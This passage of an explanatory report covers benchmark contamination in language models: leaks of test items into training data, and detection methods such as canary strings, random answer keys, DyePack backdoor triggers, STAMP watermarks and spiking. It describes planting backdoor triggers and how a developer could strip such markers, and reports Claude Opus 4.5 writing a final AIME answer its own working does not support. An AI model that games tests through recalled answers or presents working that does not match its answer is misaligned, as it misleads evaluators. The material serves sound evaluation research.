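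In the MATH experiment, one hundred copies of the test set come to about 140 million tokens, or 2% of the 6.9 billion tokens on which the largest model trained. The same copies would make up only 0.0005% of a 27-trillion-token training run like that of Soofi S, an open model from 2026, and would do far less to make such a model memorise the test.

Larger models memorise more from the same number of copies. A leak can also affect a model without changing its score. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve to the losses of their uncontaminated models and extended it to estimate the loss with unlimited computing power. Almost every model that had seen even one copy of the test set had a lower loss on it than that estimate. Extending a curve that far from such small models is speculative, but the comparison shows that a single copy lowered the loss when accuracy had barely changed.

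The effect of exposure also depends on when it happens. In LeakScale, it came at the very end of training, so no later training could weaken its effect. Developers often save their most carefully selected data, including exam-style questions and solutions, for the last stages of training. The case for small effects is therefore strongest for a few stray copies in early web text and weakest for benchmark items that get into this late material.

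### Training on reworked questions

In these experiments, the models were trained on the original items or their answers, then tested on reworded items. But a model may instead be trained on reworded items and tested on the originals, as the 13-billion-parameter model was in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*. A rewording test is even less likely to detect this kind of contamination, because the published wording is no more familiar to the model than the tester's paraphrase.

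Such training can also raise scores on questions that never leaked. Spiesberger and colleagues, who had found soft contamination throughout the training data of Olmo 3, split three benchmarks in half: MuSR (stories that require several steps of deduction), MBPP (programming tasks) and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles). They trained the 7-billion-parameter version of the model on one half of each, using exact copies of the items in some runs and reworked versions in others, with step-by-step solutions by Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested it on both halves in the original wording.

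| | Before training | Exact copies: trained half | Exact copies: other half | Reworked: trained half | Reworked: other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 87.5% | 87.9% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.1% | 53.6% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 39.2% | 36.2% |

The MuSR results for reworked items are from the versions least like the originals, while the ZebraLogic results are from simple paraphrases. On MuSR, reworked stories raised scores as much as exact copies did, and the model improved as much on stories it hadn't seen as on those it had. On ZebraLogic, paraphrases hardly raised scores, and a heavier mix of changes lowered the scores on both halves to about 28%. About half of the ZebraLogic test had already leaked into Olmo 3's training data, so the "other half" was not really unseen. On MBPP, the 7-point gain on the other half could be due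 to chance, because each score has a standard error of more than 3 points.

The MuSR result is a problem for any correction that relies on the items that didn't leak. Even if a tester knows exactly which half leaked and scores the model only on the other half, the score is 87.3%, up from 66.0% before the leak. Scores on new stories in the same style would probably be inflated too.

### A more realistic dose

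These runs used only benchmark material, so Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a smaller proportion. They had estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples match any given MBPP item. To imitate this rate, they replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary post-training examples with reworked MuSR stories, four for each of 125 items. They trained three models on this mixture for ten rounds and compared each with a copy trained on 10,000 clean examples.

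| Model | Gain on the 125 trained items | Gain on the other 125 items |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 16.9 points | 11.4 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.2 points | 9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15.3 points | 11.4 points |

All six gains are statistically significant, but Olmo's gain on the other items is fragile. The two copies did not differ halfway through training, and part of the later gap came about because the clean copy's score fell from 57.4% to 51.0%.

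The dose may also be less realistic than it appears. Spiesberger and colleagues took the rate from MBPP, whose simple Python tasks appear all over the internet, and applied it to MuSR, for which they had found no matches in the data they searched. The rate also can't simply be added up across items. At 4 in 10,000 per item, the 420 MBPP items in their experiment would account for 17% of all training examples, which is plausible only if a single text often matches many items. In the MuSR experiment, each reworked story was made from one item, and together the stories made up 5% of the training data. A benchmark like MuSR would probably take up much less of a real training set.

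### Whether such gains count as learning

A model that improves on questions it has never seen has learned something, just as a student who practises on past papers and can then answer new questions has done more than memorise. Spiesberger and colleagues call the gain shallow generalization when it extends to the rest of the benchmark but not to related tests. The main question is therefore whether the gain extends to related tests, and their evidence is mixed.

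Each benchmark was paired with a second test meant to measure a similar skill. After training on reworked MBPP tasks, Olmo 3's score on HumanEval, another set of short programming tasks, rose from 55.3% to 67.0%. This looks like ordinary learning, since the model got better at writing short programs in general. After training on MuSR stories, its score on TrueDetective, a set of detective puzzles, stayed between 28% and 30%. Random guessing gives about 24%, so the puzzles may have been too hard to show any improvement. The second test for ZebraLogic was a set of school science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles.

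To check whether any similar text would have helped, Spiesberger and colleagues also trained the model on the passages in Olmo's data that were closest to the benchmark items without matching them. MuSR scores hardly changed. But nothing in that data resembled a MuSR story, so this comparison doesn't separate learning the answers from learning the format of the test. The solutions written by Claude may also have contributed, since a better teacher model led to larger gains. Most of the 20-point improvement from 125 stories probably came from learning how MuSR stories are built and what kind of answer they require.

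Spiesberger and colleagues discuss the objection that none of this matters in practice, because models trained on examples of every common task will be useful for those tasks even if they generalise poorly to anything else. They accept this as a valid aim, but reply that developers should say so if they are pursuing it, and that a model trained this way may still fail on tasks that are really new.

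Whether the gain makes the score misleading depends on how people use the score. Someone who wants a model to write short Python functions can trust an MBPP score if the improvement carries over to other short functions, as it did here. But a MuSR score will mislead people who read it as a measure of deductive reasoning if the model has mostly learned the format. Spiesberger and colleagues propose reporting each benchmark alongside a related one on which the model scores well above chance, and being suspicious when only the first score rises.

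### GPQA questions in the training data of Soofi S

Developers deliberately train models on benchmark-style questions. In July 2026, a German research consortium released Soofi S, a German and English model with about 30 billion parameters. Its training data included QA-base, a dataset meant to contain paraphrased practice questions, in both languages, from the training portions of 25 benchmarks. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026), the consortium's report, compares QA-base with similar material in the training data of Olmo 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.

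QA-base also contained paraphrased test questions from GPQA, the set of graduate-level science questions, including its most widely reported part, GPQA Diamond. GPQA has no training portion, but its test questions are on the data-sharing site Hugging Face as a single file labeled "train" by default, and the consortium's software selected data by label. The same mistake brought in three other benchmarks, which the consortium had not used to evaluate the model.

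The leaked GPQA questions were only part of QA-base, which made up about 0.05% of the data for the second of three training stages. During that stage, the model's GPQA Diamond score rose from 32.3% to 43.4%. Droste and colleagues had been tracking the scores, but the rise didn't stand out because it was gradual and within the range of gains on other benchmarks. The model's score rose by 18.3 points on HumanEval and by 9.0 on the science and maths part of MMLU.

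Nobody knows how much of the 11-point rise came from the leak, because the consortium didn't train a copy without it. Nemotron 3 Nano is a rough comparison because it has the same architecture. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) reports that Soofi S originally scored 9.6 points higher than Nemotron on GPQA Diamond. Without GPQA, its average across the English benchmarks is only 0.6 points higher. The leak may explain the larger gap on GPQA, but the difference in training data could also have produced a large gap there, since Soofi S is 15 points ahead on a set of 500 competition maths problems too.

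A paraphrase test would probably not have revealed the leak, since the model had trained on paraphrases and their German translations. People outside the consortium discovered it by reading the public dataset. The Decoder reports that members of the project cite this as evidence that openness works. They have a point, since outsiders could not have found the same mistake in a closed model's data.

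The consortium removed GPQA from its results and recalculated the averages for all 16 models in its comparison, but their ranking stayed the same. It also withdrew a set of supposedly held-out tests because the set included GPQA. According to The Decoder, a check on unpublished questions confirmed the other results, although Ellamind, the company that ran the check, is a member of the consortium.

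To prevent a repeat, the consortium now checks each dataset against a list of approved training portions taken from the benchmarks' original publications. It also screens the final training data for n-gram overlap with its tests. The list would have kept the GPQA questions out, but the overlap screening would probably have missed most of them because they were paraphrased.

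## Canary strings, planted answers and spiked training data

Outsiders searched the training data of Soofi S, but they can't do that with a closed model. A benchmark's maker can prepare for this by including something that a model could know only from having seen the benchmark, such as a string of random characters or a randomly chosen answer. Developers can also plant test items in their own training data to measure how a model behaves on items it has certainly seen.

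### Canary strings

A canary string is a unique string that a benchmark's makers put in its files. BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, introduced the practice in 2022 with a hexadecimal code. According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the code was also meant to go into discussions of the benchmark. Many later benchmarks use a longer string that contains the BIG-bench code, so a filter for that code catches their files too.

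A developer who searches the training data for the string can delete every page that contains it, along with any paraphrases, translations and solutions on that page. The search takes very little compute and, unlike a comparison of 20-token runs, doesn't depend on how an item is worded. When Anthropic filtered the training data for Claude Opus 4.5 this way, it sometimes deleted associated documents too. It also asks people who publish a model's responses to a benchmark to include a canary string, so that developers can filter out the responses.

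*Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) describes how the string can also be used to test for exposure. A tester asks the model for the string, or gives it the first half and checks whether it completes the rest. The code is too long to guess, so a model that produces it without searching the web must have seen it in training.

### What reproducing the string shows

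Several models can produce the BIG-bench canary string. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* lists GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, followed in late 2025 by Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Another post, *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, reports that Gemini 3 Pro produces the string reliably and infers that Google likely trained the model on a broad set of benchmark data.

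A model that reproduces the canary string has trained on some page that contains it, so the developer did not remove all such pages from the training data. But the string appears in blog posts and forum threads as well as in task files, so a model could learn it without seeing a single test item. Zhang and colleagues name this as a source of false positives. Reproducing the string doesn't show which test items the model saw, if any, or whether its scores rose.

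Recall of a benchmark's tasks is better evidence of contamination than recall of its canary string. *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024), an entry on a blog of annotated links, quotes a test of GPT-4's base model on 19 tasks. The model recalled the string and large portions of the code for several tasks, including one on simple arithmetic.

Anthropic states that it filtered Claude Opus 4.5's training data on the canary string, but its public statements don't explain how the model still learned the string. The string may have appeared in a form that an exact search misses, such as with a line break in the middle, or in data that didn't go through the filter. A developer's statement that it filters on canary strings therefore doesn't guarantee that it removed every marked page.

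A model that can't produce a benchmark's canary string may still have trained on the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues point out that many copies of test items circulate without the string, that anyone can delete it from a file, and that makers often build test sets from older texts that never had one. The model may also have seen the string too rarely to memorise it. The result can also depend on how the tester words the question. GPT-4o-mini described a non-existent benchmark when a tester wrote the name as "BIG-BENCH", but recognised the real one when it was spelled as usual, "BIG-bench".

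### Filtering on the string or on the questions

Google does not filter on canary strings. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* cites Dave Orr as confirming this, and adds that Google uses other methods to remove benchmark text. The post argues that those methods are weaker because they miss benchmarks that Google didn't think of, blog posts with a model's worked solutions, and a discussion between ornithologists about a benchmark question on hummingbirds.

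In a reply under the post, a commenter who appears to be Orr calls Google's approach stronger. It searches for the benchmark questions themselves, so it should catch the worked solutions and the hummingbird discussion even if they don't contain the canary string. The commenter would use both methods.

The hummingbird example favours Google's approach, since ornithologists have no reason to paste a canary string into their discussion. A better argument for the string is that filtering on it also protects benchmarks the developer has never heard of, whereas a developer can search only for questions it has. Searching for questions can also miss a lot. The published filters that Spiesberger and colleagues rebuilt missed most matching texts, and the reply includes no comparable figure for Google's. There is a good case for using both methods, since they miss different pages and the string is easy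 to search for.

### Random answer keys

A canary string is separate from the test items, so knowing it doesn't affect the score. In 2025, Takashi Ishida and colleagues proposed putting the marker in the answers instead. They write each question so that it has several equally valid answers, and the published key accepts only one of them, chosen at random.

For example, a question might ask for the product of 7 and 8, plus either 1 or 2. Both 57 and 58 are valid, and the maker tosses a coin to decide which one goes into the key. A model that multiplies perfectly but hasn't seen the key has only a 50% chance of matching it, even if it always adds 1, because the coin toss doesn't depend on the model's habits.

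Suppose a benchmark has 200 items with two valid answers each. A model that solves them all without having seen the key should match it on about 100, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 7.1. Matching on 124 is about 3.4 standard deviations above that, and such a model would match on that many or more only about once in 2,000 runs.

The score also gives an estimate of how many keys the model has memorised. A model that has memorised the key for M items and solves the rest should match M + (200 − M)/2 keys, so a score of 124 suggests that M is 48. This assumes that the model can solve every item, and the check is much less sensitive if it can't. A model that can solve 60% of the items would match about 60 keys without memorising any. If it had memorised 50 keys, it would match those and about 45 others, and the check would miss the memorisation because the total of 95 is still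 below the limit of 100.

Random keys also make a benchmark less precise. To estimate the share of items a model can solve, the tester doubles the share of its answers that match the key, which also doubles the standard error. For a model that solves 90% of 200 items, the standard error is 7 points, versus 2 with an ordinary key. The maker can avoid this loss of precision by keeping a private key that accepts every valid answer.

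LeakScale's programming tasks work on the same principle. The right choice among four options is arbitrary, so the limit is 25%. In both cases, a score above the limit shows that the model has had access to the key, but not when. A model with web access may have opened the key during the test.

### Trigger phrases with planted answers

A benchmark's maker can also plant false answers in only a small part of it. *DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is named after the dye packs that banks hide among banknotes to mark stolen money. It adds a short phrase, such as "Trust your intuition", to some multiple-choice questions and gives every question with that phrase the same stored answer, whether or not it is correct. A model trained on the file learns to choose that answer when the phrase appears. Security researchers call this a backdoor and the phrase its trigger.

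In a demonstration, Cheng and colleagues replaced a tenth of the questions in part of MMLU-Pro with questions that had planted answers. Llama-2-7B-Chat chose the planted answer on 9.2% of these before training on the modified set and on 97.5% after one pass through it. One pass of training also raised its accuracy on the unmodified questions from 16.1% to 47.5%.

With only one trigger, false alarms would be common. A model that always picks C when it is unsure has a one-in-ten chance of matching a planted answer among ten options. DyePack therefore uses several triggers and draws the planted answer for each independently at random. The tester finds the model's most frequent answer to the questions with each trigger, and counts a hit if it is the planted one. With B triggers and K possible answers, the probability that an unexposed model gets at least t hits is

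P(hits ≥ t) = Σ C(B, i) × (1/K)^i × (1 − 1/K)^(B − i), summed from i = t to B

where C(B, i) is the number of ways to choose i triggers out of B. With eight triggers and ten options, the probability of seven or more hits is 8 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9 + 0.1⁸, which is 0.00000073, or less than one in a million.

Cheng and colleagues tested five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters before and after one pass of training on the marked files. With eight triggers, every model got at least seven hits on MMLU-Pro and eight on Big-Bench-Hard, a set of difficult BIG-bench tasks, after training. No model got more than one hit before training. With a single trigger, two of the five models got a hit on MMLU-Pro by chance before training.

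The method also works on questions without answer options. For Alpaca, a set of open-ended instructions, the planted answers began with fixed phrases such as "I love questions like this!". Four of the exposed models got all eight hits and Llama-2 got four. The paper lists the probability of a false alarm at four hits as 5.02%, but its formula gives 0.50%, so the evidence against Llama-2 is stronger than the published figure suggests.

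The calculated false-alarm rate averages over all possible draws of the planted answers. Once the maker publishes one draw, it affects similar models in the same way. If C is the planted answer for most triggers, every model with a habit of choosing C will look contaminated. Such a draw is very unlikely with eight triggers, but quite possible with one or two.

The method has no corresponding guarantee of detecting contamination. In the main experiments, the models trained only on the marked file, as the last step of their training, so a single pass had about as strong an effect as it could. A few copies early in pretraining would have less effect. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that detection depends on whether the model learns the backdoor. Models learned it better from larger files, and fewer triggers generally worked best for small benchmarks, probably because each trigger then has more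 examples.

### Watermarked rephrasings

False answers damage a benchmark slightly, so Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025) put the marker in the wording instead in *STAMP Your Content*. A language model rewrites every test item several times. The benchmark's maker publishes one version and keeps the others private. The published wording should be more predictable to a model that has trained on it than the wording of the private versions.

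The rewriting model adds a watermark, a statistical preference for certain words. Before it writes each token, a formula divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, based on a secret key and the preceding tokens. The program then raises the score of every green token by a fixed amount, so the model chooses them more often. Each version has its own key, so one might have "purchased" where another has "bought".

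The test uses perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model. It is e to the power of the average negative log-probability of the text's tokens. For each item, the tester subtracts the average perplexity of the private versions from that of the published one. If d is the mean of these differences over n items and s is their standard deviation, the test statistic is

t = d / (s / √n)

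A value well below zero is evidence of exposure. A large benchmark can reveal even a slight preference. With 1,000 items, a mean difference of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 2, t is −3.2, and a value that low would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times.

Comparing the maker's original text with a machine's rephrasing would not be a fair test, because language models tend to assign higher probability to machine-written text even if they weren't trained on it. Rastogi and colleagues avoid this by having the same model write every version. They also trained a simple program to tell texts apart using only word counts. It could usually distinguish human originals from rephrasings, but it did no better than chance at distinguishing two rephrasings with different keys.

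They then continued training Pythia 1B, a small open model, on 6.7 billion tokens that included one copy each of four watermarked benchmarks. Each benchmark made up less than 0.001% of the text. The test detected all four, with p-values (the probability of such a result by chance) between 0.0000066 and 0.0007. Rephrasing the benchmarks without a watermark also made them detectable, but with p-values 18 to 212 times higher.

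The test gave no false alarms on the four benchmarks, with p-values of at least 0.31 for the original Pythia model. As a harder check, Rastogi and colleagues watermarked other items from the same benchmarks with the same public keys and tested the exposed model on those. The p-values were at least 0.15, so the test responds to the items themselves and not just to the watermark's style.

Detecting a single copy is impressive, but 6.7 billion tokens is very little training text, and Soofi S trained on about 4,000 times as much. The evidence weakened as Rastogi and colleagues added more training text, although it changed little between 4 and 6 billion tokens. Larger models memorise more, which may make up for some of the difference, but nobody knows how much.

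The rewriting can also change the meaning of the questions. Reassuringly, five models scored within about three points of their original results on the marked benchmarks and kept the same ranking. But most of them were too far apart for small errors to have reordered them. Rastogi and colleagues also marked abstracts of research papers and asked the papers' authors to judge 40 of them. The authors wanted minor edits to 11 and major edits to one. A mistake that needs only a minor edit in an abstract might change the answer to a test question.

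### Spiking the training data

Detecting a leak doesn't show what the model would have scored without it. The formula for clean accuracy uses the share of items the model memorised, which a developer doesn't know if it can't find every leak. The developer has to estimate how likely the model is to have seen each item.

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose "spiking", in which developers add randomly chosen test items to the training data at known rates and keep others out. Developers can then compare how the model behaves on the two groups.

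#### The Hubble models

To test a correction for contamination, researchers need to know what the model would have scored without contamination. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, released pairs of models that let researchers measure this. One model in each pair was trained on ordinary English web text, and the other on the same text with book passages, biographies and test items added. The models have 1 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens.

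The researchers first removed web pages that already contained the texts they planned to add, so they knew how often each text appeared. They then randomly assigned test items to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The additions totalled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.016% of the larger dataset, and did not reduce the models' general abilities. Models memorised less from the same number of copies when the rest of the training data was larger. They could also forget texts that appeared only early in training.

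The spiking study used the pair of models with 8 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens. Half of the test items, about 4,000, were the spiked items. From the other half, the researchers drew 1,000 tests of 500 questions each, in which 30% of the items had leaked. They treated the unexposed model's accuracy on the same questions as the true clean score.

#### From a score to a probability

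A developer needs a measure that tends to be higher for items the model has seen. Wei and colleagues took it from membership tests, which look at the probabilities that a model gives to an item's tokens. They turned it into a probability of contamination by Platt scaling, which fits the curve

m = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + b × s)))

where s is the membership score and m is the probability that the item leaked. The spiked items supply the values of a and b.

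How well this works depends mostly on how often an item appeared. The study measures it by the chance that a leaked item gets a higher membership score than a clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The four membership scores reached 0.50 to 0.57 for items that appeared once, 0.66 to 0.79 for 16 copies, and at least 0.98 for 64 or 256 copies. Better membership scores might not help much with single copies, since even comparing the model with its unexposed twin, which no real developer has, reached at most 0.60.

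The second input is the probability that the model would have answered an item correctly without exposure to it. Wei and colleagues estimated this from how confidently another model, such as Qwen3 8B, gave the gold answer, and calibrated the estimate on items that had not leaked.

#### Four estimates of the clean score

For item i, let yᵢ be 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if not. Let mᵢ be the probability that the item leaked, and qᵢ the probability that a clean model would have answered it correctly. With n items, the study compares four estimates of the clean accuracy:

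- Naive: (1/n) × Σ yᵢ
- Reweighted: Σ (1 − mᵢ) yᵢ / Σ (1 − mᵢ)
- Imputed: (1/n) × Σ qᵢ
- Combined: (1/n) × Σ [mᵢ qᵢ + (1 − mᵢ) yᵢ]

The naive estimate is the ordinary score. Reweighting gives less weight to items that probably leaked. Imputation replaces the model's answers with the predictions. The combined estimate relies on the prediction where a leak is likely and on the model's answer where it isn't. A four-item test shows how far the four estimates can differ.

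| Item | Result (y) | Chance of a leak (m) | Chance of a clean correct answer (q) | Reweighting: weight | Combined: credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |

The naive estimate is 3/4, or 0.75. The weights add up to 2.5, and the weights of the correct answers add up to 1.5, so the reweighted estimate is 1.5/2.5, or 0.60. The predictions average 0.475. The credits in the last column add up to 2.06, so the combined estimate is 2.06/4, or 0.515.

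Most of the difference comes from item 1, a hard question that the model answered correctly and had probably seen. Reweighting nearly removes the question, which makes the remaining test easier than the original. The combined estimate keeps the question and counts it as probably wrong.

The combined estimate is also flawed, because it gives too much credit for items the model gets wrong. If the model had got item 3 wrong, the item would still have received a credit of 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3. But seeing an item rarely makes a model do worse on it, so a model that hadn't seen it would probably have got it wrong too.

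#### How well the corrections work

The table gives the root mean square error of each estimate on MMLU, in percentage points. This is a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large errors.

| | Random items, 1 copy | Random items, 16 copies | Random items, 64 or 256 copies | Easy items, 64 or 256 copies | Hard items, 64 or 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.8 | 6.4 | 13.1 | 0.5 | 29.2 |
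| Reweighted | 1.7 | 4.5 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 22.3 |
| Imputed | 3.5 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 15.5 | 10.5 |
| Combined | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 11.2 | 15.4 |

When random items leak many times, the combined estimate reduces the error from 13.1 points to 1.8. Single copies are hard to detect, but the error with them is only 1.8 points even without correction.

Corrections can make a score less accurate if the leaked items are easy. The model would have answered most of them correctly anyway, so the naive score is almost right, while the combined estimate is off by 11.2 points. This may be common, since the CodeForces matches in Olmo 3's data also skewed towards easier problems. A developer who doesn't know which items leaked can't easily tell whether a correction will help.

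No estimate was best on every benchmark. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the naive estimate was off by 24.0 points under heavy random exposure. The combined estimate reduced the error to 9.1 points, but imputation alone reduced it to 1.4.

Wei and colleagues also compared spiking with a rule by Aaditya Singh and colleagues (2024) that needs no spiked items. The rule drops the items whose removal lowers the score most clearly. In most settings tested, it did worse than making no correction. However, the paper prints the same six error values for this rule on MMLU and on WinoGrande, so at least one of those rows is probably a copying mistake.

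#### How many items to spike

Ten spiked items are enough to calibrate the reweighted estimate when the other leaks are heavy, because Platt scaling fits only two parameters. The ten should include items with different numbers of copies in the training data. If a developer instead used ten clean items as a small new test, the standard error of the score could be as high as 16 points. The imputed and combined estimates need several hundred examples because they rely on predicting which items a clean model would answer correctly.

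The spiked items can come from outside the benchmark that the developer wants to correct. Wei and colleagues calibrated the reweighted estimate on Wikipedia passages and applied it to heavily leaked test items. The error fell from 13.1 to 5.5 points on MMLU (calibrating on MMLU itself brought it to 4.7) and from 24.0 to 5.8 on PopQA. With a lighter leak of 16 copies per test item, the error on MMLU rose slightly, from 6.4 to 6.9. If leaks are heavy enough, a developer could therefore add a few general texts to the training data once and use them later to correct scores on benchmarks that did not exist during training.

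### What each marker needs and what destroys it

| | What the check requires | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Canary string | For filtering, the developer's cooperation; for detection, only answers from the model | Copies without the string |
| Random answer key | Answers from the model | New answers to the questions |
| DyePack | Answers from the model | Removing items with wrong answers, or rewording the triggers |
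| STAMP | The probabilities the model gives to tokens | Rewording the published text |
| Spiking | The developer's cooperation during training | Leaks that differ from the spiked items |

Developers have little reason to help expose their own inflated scores. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues examined 30 models and found that only nine came with enough information to judge the overlap between training and test data. Anyone who can put questions to a model can use random answer keys or DyePack without the developer's help. STAMP needs token probabilities for texts the tester supplies. Open models provide these, but many commercial services do not.

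A developer that wants to cheat can remove most markers. It can find a canary string with one search and delete it. To remove DyePack's items, it can have a strong model answer the whole benchmark and discard the questions where the model disagrees with the stored answer. This would also discard genuine items that the model got wrong, but enough would remain to inflate the score. Cheng and colleagues accept that defences against backdoors exist but argue that the extra work would still deter some developers.

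Accidental leaks can also lose their markers, because people reword and translate test items. A fresh paraphrase of a STAMP item is no closer to the published version than to the private ones, so the test has little to detect. Random answer keys survive rewording better. If someone rewords the question about 7 and 8 but copies the answer 57, the marker is still there. A model that writes a new solution, however, may add 2 instead of 1, which removes the marker. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote new solutions for the reworked items in the experiments by Spiesberger and colleagues, so a random key would probably not have revealed that kind of exposure.

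Spiking has a similar weakness, although nobody can strip its marker. The Hubble models in the study were trained on exact copies, so the results don't show whether the estimates work for paraphrases. Wei and colleagues suggest extending the study to other pairs of models, and the Hubble release already includes some that were trained on paraphrases. Timing could also matter. If the spiked items appear throughout pretraining but the real leak is in the last stage, the calibration will underestimate how well the model remembers the leaked items.

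Spiking is also designed to leave some score inflation uncorrected. Training on some items can raise the score on the others, as it did with the MuSR stories. Wei and colleagues count these gains as generalisation, so a developer could identify every leaked story, reweight the score perfectly, and still report a much higher score than before the leak.

A benchmark's maker has to add a canary string, a random key, trigger phrases or a watermark before publishing it, so it is too late to add them to MMLU and GPQA. Spiking can still help with old benchmarks, because the model developer adds the items to the next model's training data. The team behind Apertus, an open model, did something similar when it inserted marked texts into its training data to study memorisation, partly to meet European rules.

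## Recall that is too exact to be derived

If a model produces something correct that doesn't follow from its working or from anything in the prompt, that is evidence of recall, even without a changed question or a planted marker. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 includes an example in which the model answers a question from AIME, the American school mathematics competition.

The problem is to find the probability that a random subset of the positive divisors of 2025 is nonempty and has a least common multiple of 2025. The required answer is m + n, where m/n is that probability in lowest terms.

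Since 2025 = 3⁴ × 5², it has 15 divisors, which form 2¹⁵ (32,768) subsets. The least common multiple is 2025 only if at least one member is divisible by 3⁴ and at least one is divisible by 5². Twelve divisors aren't divisible by 3⁴, so 2¹² subsets fail the first condition. Ten aren't divisible by 5², so 2¹⁰ subsets fail the second. Eight are divisible by neither, so 2⁸ subsets fail both conditions, and the solver has to add them back after subtracting them twice:

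2¹⁵ − 2¹² − 2¹⁰ + 2⁸ = 27,904

The probability is 27,904/32,768, or 109/128, and the answer is 109 + 128 = 237.

Claude Opus 4.5 also reached 27,904. It then subtracted 1 for the empty set, although the formula had already excluded it. That left 27,903/32,768, which is in lowest terms. The numerator and denominator add up to 60,671, but the model wrote that their sum was 237.

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random slip would produce the right one about one time in a thousand. The model might have worked out 237 without writing down the steps, as models can for some problems. Recall is more likely, because Anthropic found reworded AIME questions and solutions in the training data. A grader that checks only the final answer would mark this response correct, even though its working leads to a wrong answer.

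Researchers also try to bring out such signs by giving a model the beginning of an item to see whether it writes the rest, asking for details the task leaves out, or making it answer without the reasoning or tools it should need.

### Completing an item from its opening

In *Time Travel in LLMs* (2023), Shahriar Golchin and Mihai Surdeanu gave models a dataset's name, the part an item came from, and the item's opening words, then asked them to complete the item. Mingqi Wu and colleagues used a completion test in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) and found that Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, could complete the text of many problems in MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. This cast doubt on studies that had used Qwen's MATH-500 scores to show that a training method improved reasoning.

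Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Reasoning*, ran a similar test on Qwen2.5-Math with problems from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, which its developers say they used. The model received only the first 40% of each question and wrote 16 continuations. At least one continuation reached the right answer for 39.8% of the GSM8K problems and 38.6% of the MATH problems.

When Lan and colleagues paraphrased the questions first, these figures fell to 17.6% and 19.1%. A completion test therefore depends heavily on the exact wording and can easily miss a model that trained on reworded items. Some of the successes may be luck, since a model that gets 16 tries at a small whole number will sometimes guess it. Running the same test on unseen questions would show how often that happens, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

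### Naming the file without seeing the code

Programming tasks contain more details that a model shouldn't be able to guess. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, the model gets an issue, which is a user's report of a problem, and the project's code from before the fix. It has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. Some tests check the fix, and others check that nothing else has broken.

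In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic only the issue and the project's name, with no code, and asked which file needed changing. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the path of a file in the gold patch. OpenAI's o3 was right on 76% of the tasks.

Some of this could come from general knowledge of the projects. A programmer who knows Django, a framework for building websites, might guess that a problem with the username check is in the file `django/contrib/auth/validators.py`. Liang and colleagues therefore ran the same test on other tasks from the original SWE-bench, on newer issues from the same projects, and on issues from seven popular projects outside the benchmark, such as NumPy and PyTorch.

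| | SWE-bench Verified | Other SWE-bench tasks | Newer issues, same projects | Outside projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3: right file | 76% | 69% | 59% | 55% |
| o3: right file, no path or import in the issue | 70% | 63% | 50% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4: right file | 73% | 71% | 56% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4: overlap with the gold functions | 34.9% | 28.7% | 18.2% | 13.9% |

According to the abstract, accuracy on the outside projects was at most 53%, but the paper's chart shows 55% for o3 and 56% for Claude Opus 4. Either way, the best models scored roughly 20 points higher on SWE-bench Verified.

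Most of o3's drop occurs between SWE-bench Verified and the newer issues from the same projects. Knowing how a project is organised should help with both sets of issues, so it doesn't easily explain this part of the drop. Liang and colleagues conclude that the models remember particular issues and their fixes. However, engineers chose the tasks in SWE-bench Verified partly because the issues were clear, and a clear issue makes the file easier to guess. Some newer issues may also concern files that didn't exist when the model's training data ended.

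The last row of the table comes from a second test. Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that the gold patch changes, then asked the models to write them from the issue, the functions' names and the rest of the file. They measured how many of the 5-token sequences in a model's functions also occur in the gold versions. Claude Opus 4's overlap was nearly twice as high on SWE-bench Verified as on newer issues. But a fix usually leaves most of a function unchanged, and the Claude models' functions were only a few percentage points closer to the fixed version than to the faulty one. The models were mostly remembering code they could have read in the real test.

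In a third test, the models received only the lines before each change and had to write what came next. Claude Opus 4 reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of the tasks, and o3-mini did so in 11.7%. However, a passage can be a single obvious line, and Liang and colleagues didn't run this test on newer issues for comparison.

These results are good evidence that the models had seen the projects and probably many of the issues, but they don't show how much the scores were inflated. In the real test, a model can search the code for the faulty file, so remembering its path saves a few steps but will rarely determine whether the fix works.

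### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

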